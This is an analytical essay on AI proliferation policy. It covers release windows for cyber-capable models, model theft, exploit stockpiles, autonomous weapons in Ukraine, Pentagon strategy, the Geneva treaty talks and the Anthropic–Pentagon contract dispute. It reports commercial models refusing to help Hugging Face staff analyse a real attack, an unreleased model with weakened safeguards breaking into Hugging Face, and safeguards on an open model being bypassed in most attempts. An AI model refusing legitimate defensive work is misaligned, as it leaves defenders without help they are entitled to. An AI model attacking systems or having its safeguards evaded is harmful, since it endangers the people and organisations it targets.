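A longer window helps little against a fast adversary. With λ = 4 and μ = 4, doubling the window from six months to a year raises the defenders' chance from 49 to 50 per cent, while doubling their speed raises it to 67 per cent. A company that wants to protect people should therefore spend more on getting fixes installed than on keeping the model secret for longer. Very short windows help little against either adversary. Z.ai's two weeks give defenders who need three months a 13 or 14 per cent chance.

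The formula assumes that the adversary is equally likely to get a substitute at any moment, including the first week. This is reasonable for theft, which can happen at any time, but not for rival releases, which have fairly regularly come about five months after the closed models. If the adversary always took exactly five months, defenders who need three months on average would finish first 81 per cent of the time. The formula gives 60 per cent for an adversary who takes five months on average. Glasswing's chances were therefore probably better than the formula's estimate, at least for the large companies in it.

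Commey also warns that the lag between model releases is not the same as the time an adversary needs to obtain and use a model. A state may steal a model before an open equivalent is released, while a criminal gang may take months to make use of a model it could have downloaded in a day. Nobody has measured how long such theft or adoption takes, or how quickly defenders with access to a model use it to install protections.

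The head start also covers only the defenders whom the company chose. ORF Middle East, a think tank, objects that American companies give only a few hundred organisations access to their most capable models, and cannot predict who will be attacked next when they choose them. Restriction can even leave the victim worse equipped than the attacker. In July an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines.

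Commey makes this objection precise with a model in which restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders over time whenever adversaries find substitutes faster. This may be common, since a spy agency, unlike a small hospital, can steal a model. But open release also arms criminals who would never have found a substitute. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31 per cent, permanent restriction in 18 per cent, and open release with almost no safeguards in 7 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the range of assumptions, and with a wider range permanent restriction was best almost as often as open release with safeguards.

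Safeguards on open models are weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same methods failed against Anthropic's protected models. Ament and colleagues triggered no refusals, although they described their attacks as a security exercise. The safeguards may still deter people who would give up after one attempt.

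### Building, using and releasing

A leading state, or a company in one, can build a model that can attack computers without using it to do so, and can use it without releasing it. The three positions disagree much more about releasing these models than about building them.

A leading state would gain little by refusing to build such models, because its rivals are only months behind and models that get better at programming largely get better at attacking computer systems too. It would also give up the best tool for finding flaws in its own systems. Even those who favour holding back want a weapon nearly ready, and a nearly ready model has already been trained and tested. But an AI company cannot count on keeping a finished model harmless, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, and it also has to protect the weights from theft. Supporters of limits could reasonably ask for strict rules on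 how companies test and guard their strongest models, even if rivals do not adopt them, since a company loses little of its lead by following them.

A government reveals less about its weapon when it attacks with a model than when it attacks with an exploit. The target may recover the exploit and may learn that an AI directed the attack, but the model stays on the attacker's computers. Using the model should therefore do little to help rivals get one sooner, and by the worked calculation it can be worthwhile even when the lead is only five months. This supports the case for fielding first, and Elbaum recommends that the Pentagon get new models before the public does, with a supply of fresh data to adapt them. The advantage may still be modest, since in Lohn's game even a very strong move gained little once the opponent adapted.

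These models also change the value of a stockpile of exploits. Suppose that rivals with similar models find 30 per cent of a government's secret flaws each year, up from the roughly 6 per cent that the RAND study found for earlier years. The chance of a flaw staying secret for five years would then fall from 75 per cent to 17 per cent. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, persistence falls, so waiting for a better occasion makes less sense. An agency should either use a flaw soon or report it to the software's maker, which strengthens the case for disclosing flaws like the one behind EternalBlue.

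The leader has most to lose when it releases a model. If rivals could match a released model in five months, but would need eight if they could not query or distil it, release would give the leader a five-month lead and arm its rivals three months sooner. Release would then be worthwhile unless a month of facing armed rivals did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a month of lead did good. Supporters of fielding first would accept that trade-off, partly because sales pay for the next model. Those who prefer to wait would give defenders the model before the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and set the public release date by how many defenders have installed their fixes. Nobody knows whether rivals would really need three more months without access. If GLM-5.3 owed little to American models, release speeds rivals up by less, and the main reason to delay is to protect people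 at home.

The case for negotiated limits is strongest for model releases, because everyone can see when a company publishes weights, while no inspector could easily check whether a state was training a model to find flaws or using one to spy. The United States and China could agree that their companies would give defenders access to any model above a tested level of skill several months before publishing it. The delay would help protect Chinese hospitals and factories, which also run old software, but it would hold back the open releases that win Chinese companies users abroad and let smaller countries avoid depending on American firms. American negotiators could offer Chinese software makers a place among the early defenders, although this would give Chinese companies an earlier chance to distil the models. The offer would be worth more while the Americans are still five months ahead.

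## Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has switched it on, can select and attack targets without further human action. A landmine also explodes without a human decision, but it does not search for targets. A homing missile is only semi-autonomous, because a person has chosen its target.

The Pentagon also treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person has chosen a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a case where this is unclear. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks nearby, it is hard to say whether a person chose the targets. Pentagon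 policy also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats said in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

### What armed forces already use

Navies have used autonomous weapons for defence for decades. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and shoot down an incoming missile by itself, because a sailor would be too slow. Such systems make mistakes. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, which are largely automated, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq and killed three airmen.

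Weapons that go looking for targets are more controversial. These four show how much they vary:

| Weapon | Made in | What it can do without an operator | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Israel | Circles for hours, then dives on enemy radars | In service since the 1990s; exported to several countries |
| Kargu-2 | Turkey | Recognises targets by camera and attacks them | Used in Libya in 2020 |
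| V2U | Russia | Finds its way by comparing the ground with stored images, then searches for targets | Used in Ukraine since 2025 |
| "Spiderweb" drones | Ukraine | Continue to a target that planners have chosen if the radio link fails | 117 launched at Russian air bases in June 2025 |

UN investigators reported in 2021 that Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya, but nobody has shown publicly whether the drones chose their own targets. The Spiderweb drones had human pilots for most of the flight and would not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

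Both armies in Ukraine turned to autonomy mainly because of jamming. A pilot who loses the video signal in the last few hundred metres usually misses, so engineers added software that locks on to the target and finishes the attack. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An attacker would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These are estimates from people close to the Ukrainian programme, but even half the improvement would greatly help an army short of pilots.

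The United States has been more cautious, at least in its written policy. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy only determines which weapons need an extra review, though many people inside and outside the department wrongly believe it bans some. Tan infers from the directive that the Pentagon has not authorised any fully autonomous weapon for attack, and knows of no report to the contrary, but the department has never said so directly. It is working on some weapons that might qualify as fully autonomous, including armed jet skis under Project Whiplash.

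### Fielding first

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, argued for speed in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In this memorandum of 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary, wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a late weapon is more dangerous than one that does not do quite what its makers intended. One project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to invent ways of fighting with AI and against it. Another aims to turn intelligence about enemy weapons into American weapons "in hours not years".

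Hegseth does not discuss whether American weapons might speed up rivals' weapons development, presumably because he takes their progress for granted. He expects the United States to stay ahead by sending improvements to its troops faster than the enemy can adapt. That works only if the leading state is good at making small, frequent changes.

At the end of September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November under which planners must name a commander for the president to consider by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. A command of this kind needs a law from Congress, but the planners wrote that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has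 if Congress does not act.

Hegseth named the effort Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English archers with longbows beat a larger French army in armour. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. The French could have made as many longbows as they liked, but the weapon was slow to spread because an archer needed years of practice to use one well. Guidance software spreads more easily, since anyone who has the file can do without the skill that a drone pilot takes weeks or months to learn.

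### The Kalashnikovs of tomorrow

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter on autonomous weapons. Thousands of AI researchers signed it, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, an arms race was virtually inevitable, and that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they wrote, autonomous weapons needed no rare materials, so every serious army could mass-produce them, and terrorists and warlords would eventually buy them on the black market.

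The signatories wanted a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, so their remedy is a negotiated limit. But their reasoning is the same as St Vincent's, and it gives the strongest powers a reason to hold back with or without a treaty. Weaker enemies need a cheap way to kill particular people or to attack without pilots much more than American forces do.

Eleven years later the forecast looks half right. Several countries make such weapons, their parts are cheap, and no ban exists. The black market is harder to assess, but armed groups that use drones still seem to rely mostly on pilots or fixed coordinates. The signatories were less accurate about the cause. They expected a major power to set off the race by going first, but the main trigger was the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which each side jammed the other's drones. Both countries would have faced jamming whatever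 the United States did.

The signatories could also have extended their comparison with the Kalashnikov to exports. The Soviet Union deliberately spread the rifle by giving allied governments licences and whole factories and by shipping rifles to movements it supported. Israel similarly spread the Harpy, though for money. It sold the weapon to China in the 1990s, and China later displayed a very similar one of its own. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* lists South Korea and India among the other buyers. A government that worries about cheap copies should probably worry more about who exports the weapon than about who fields it first.

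Holding back has also lost supporters. In a January 2026 speech at a base of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, Hegseth credited Musk with the Pentagon's new approach of deleting requirements and accelerating "like hell".

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that already restricts mines and incendiary weapons. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding agreement by 2026. Support for one is broad. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Midway through November's conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

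The members decide by consensus, however, so a single government can stop them. Before the conference, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft treaty by 2028. Seven countries had wanted to finish in 2027. The conference agreed only to start developing rules. Ziegler (2026) stresses in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia, which has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough, also resisted binding rules.

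The United States has a weaker bargaining position on autonomous weapons than it had on the atomic bomb or MIRVs. In 1946 it could offer to give up a weapon nobody else had. It has no such lead now, since Russia and Ukraine already use autonomous weapons every day. An agreement would therefore have to rest on dangers every government fears, such as a machine starting a war by accident or an assassin with a box of small drones.

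The same convention has produced one timely ban, in 1995, when its members outlawed lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had fielded them widely. Governments have mostly complied, but they gave up little because armies had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. Armies have no such substitute for a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

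In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon for its Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Hegseth hardened the Pentagon's position in his January 2026 strategy by telling officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The talks failed, and in March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which shut it out of military contracts.

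Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated basic rights. Hegseth and President Trump accused the company of endangering American lives for ideological reasons. The Pentagon's more serious argument was that if officers come to depend on a model whose supplier has restricted what it will do, the model might refuse a task at a critical moment.

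The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views and blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for its terms, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause operations to fail. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to one, because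 it had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

Earlier refusals suggest that one supplier can do little to stop a weapon. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. The Lowy Institute reports that American forces in the Persian Gulf now use Maven, with help from the software company Palantir, to speed up targeting tenfold. An individual can do even less. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a popular free program that finds objects in video. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped this research, partly because of its military uses. Other programmers released the next version two months later.

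The Pentagon is also making its suppliers easier to replace. Hegseth's strategy requires systems that let outside companies swap components without the main contractor's help, and aims to put new AI models into use within 30 days of their public release. In June Trump signed a memorandum that tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models from several companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) notes that it also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

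Withholding Claude also does little to limit autonomous drones, because the software that a small drone uses to recognise vehicles in images runs on a chip the size of a bank card. Large models like Claude matter more for planning operations, sorting intelligence and proposing targets. Anthropic's refusal has therefore probably not delayed any drones, though it may have slowed some of that other work while the Pentagon changed suppliers.

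Because there are only a few capable suppliers, a refusal can still matter if most of them join it. This may explain why the administration did more than cancel the contract, since other companies could see the consequences of refusing. Refusal also matters if the supplier is right that the weapon is unreliable. Generals will learn this eventually, but a supplier that has tested the model knows it earlier, and the officers buying the weapon can act on the warning even if they find another seller.

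### Parts, data and copying

No one has published a reliable figure for how much of an autonomous weapon comes from the civilian market, but the known examples suggest that most of it does. When Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a V2U drone, it found a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia module, a type that robot makers buy for a few hundred dollars. The Spiderweb drones flew with ArduPilot, free autopilot software that hobbyists began writing in the 2000s. Redmon and his colleagues published the YOLO object detector in June 2015, a month before the open letter, so the basic method was already public when the signatories asked governments not to begin.

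Organisational change may be scarcer than technology. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software will decide the next war more than drones will, but it also calls for organisational changes in doctrine, tactics and training. Hegseth seems to agree, since much of his strategy concerns obstacles inside the Pentagon, such as slow security approvals and offices that will not share data, and it creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" to waive rules. The slow American adoption of LUCAS, the copy of Iran's Shahed, suggests that he has identified the right problem and that a lead in AI research does not by itself produce a lead in weapons.

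Data may be the one technical input that rivals cannot buy. Hegseth counts two decades of combat data among the American advantages that no other military can match, but most of it comes from wars against insurgents who had no jammers and few vehicles. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone video of the front. That video is much closer to the data needed to train a guidance program, and Russia presumably has its own collection.

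Leads in Ukraine have been short. In 2024 Russia began using drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Ukrainian units had captured one by that spring and were flying their own in large numbers by early 2025, about a year later. Copying such a drone takes a few engineers and a supply of cable. When the advance is in software, a captured drone may give a rival the program itself, unless its makers have encrypted it or made it erase itself.

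Suppose that new guidance software gives its first owner nine months before the enemy copies it. The enemy faces the same jamming, so without a copy it would have written its own version three months after that. By the worked calculation, fielding the software is worthwhile unless a month of facing the copy does more than three times as much harm as a month of sole possession does good. For two armies already at war, this is enough to justify fielding it. A month of sole possession is worth much less to the United States in peacetime, but American restraint would also delay Russia and China very little, since they can learn from the war in Ukraine regardless.

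Armed groups are a different case, because many of them could not develop such a weapon alone for years. But they seem more likely to get it through Russian or Iranian shipments, or Chinese consumer drones, than through American fielding.

### Checking a limit on software

Flight tests would have revealed a Soviet MIRV, but an inspector examining a drone cannot tell whether it needs a person's approval to attack. The same aircraft, camera and chip can work either way, and an engineer can change the setting with a software update after the inspection. Even a well-known strike may leave no proof of whether a person approved it, as the unresolved case of the Kargu-2 in Libya shows.

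Inspectors would learn more from reading the code, but they would also learn how to beat the weapon. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival also exposes weaknesses it could exploit in a war. Daley's example is the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They could not settle this and other differences, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. The problem is especially hard for a guidance program, because knowing which shapes it looks for is most of what an enemy needs to fool it.

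Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs and let each other monitor them. This might work for the strongest general models, because data centres and their power supplies are big enough to find. But the program in a drone is so small that a single office computer can train it, so the monitoring would miss it.

Governments could more easily check limits on things they can see. They could agree not to export small drones that attack people without an operator, or require such weapons to record each human approval so that investigators could examine the log after a disputed strike. A state could fake the log, but it would have to persuade its own officers to help. Such an agreement would resemble the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors and relies mostly on states not wanting the weapons much. Armies want autonomy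 much more than they wanted biological weapons, so the agreement would probably hold for attacks on individual people before it held for attacks on tanks and radars.

The difficulty of checking whether a weapon is autonomous also reduces what a leading state gains by fielding one as a threat. The Lowy Institute describes a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 fire automatically on any Soviet ship that crosses the line. The threat might be very effective, because no American could lose his nerve. But the Americans would have to convince Moscow that no one controlled the ships, and Moscow might reasonably think they were bluffing.

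### How far the drone record applies

Exporters did more to spread armed drones than the American example did, and the Harpy's sales suggest that they will do the same for autonomous weapons. Something other than money has held the United States back in both cases. The people with most to fear are again likely to live in countries whose governments or neighbours buy the weapon cheaply, and to have no say in whether anyone builds it.

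The United States kept its lead in armed Predators for a long time because rivals needed satellites, airfields and trained crews to match them. A lead in autonomous weapons would not last as long, because a rival that already has cheap drones can add autonomy with a chip and a software file.

Autonomy also weakens one of the main defences against cheap drones, because jamming works much less well on a drone that needs no signal. An army can launch only as many piloted drones at once as it has pilots, but the number of autonomous drones depends on factories, and China makes most of the world's small civilian drones. This hurts the United States if it has to fight China, though it may help the United States against a small state or a militia, which can more easily train pilots than build a factory.
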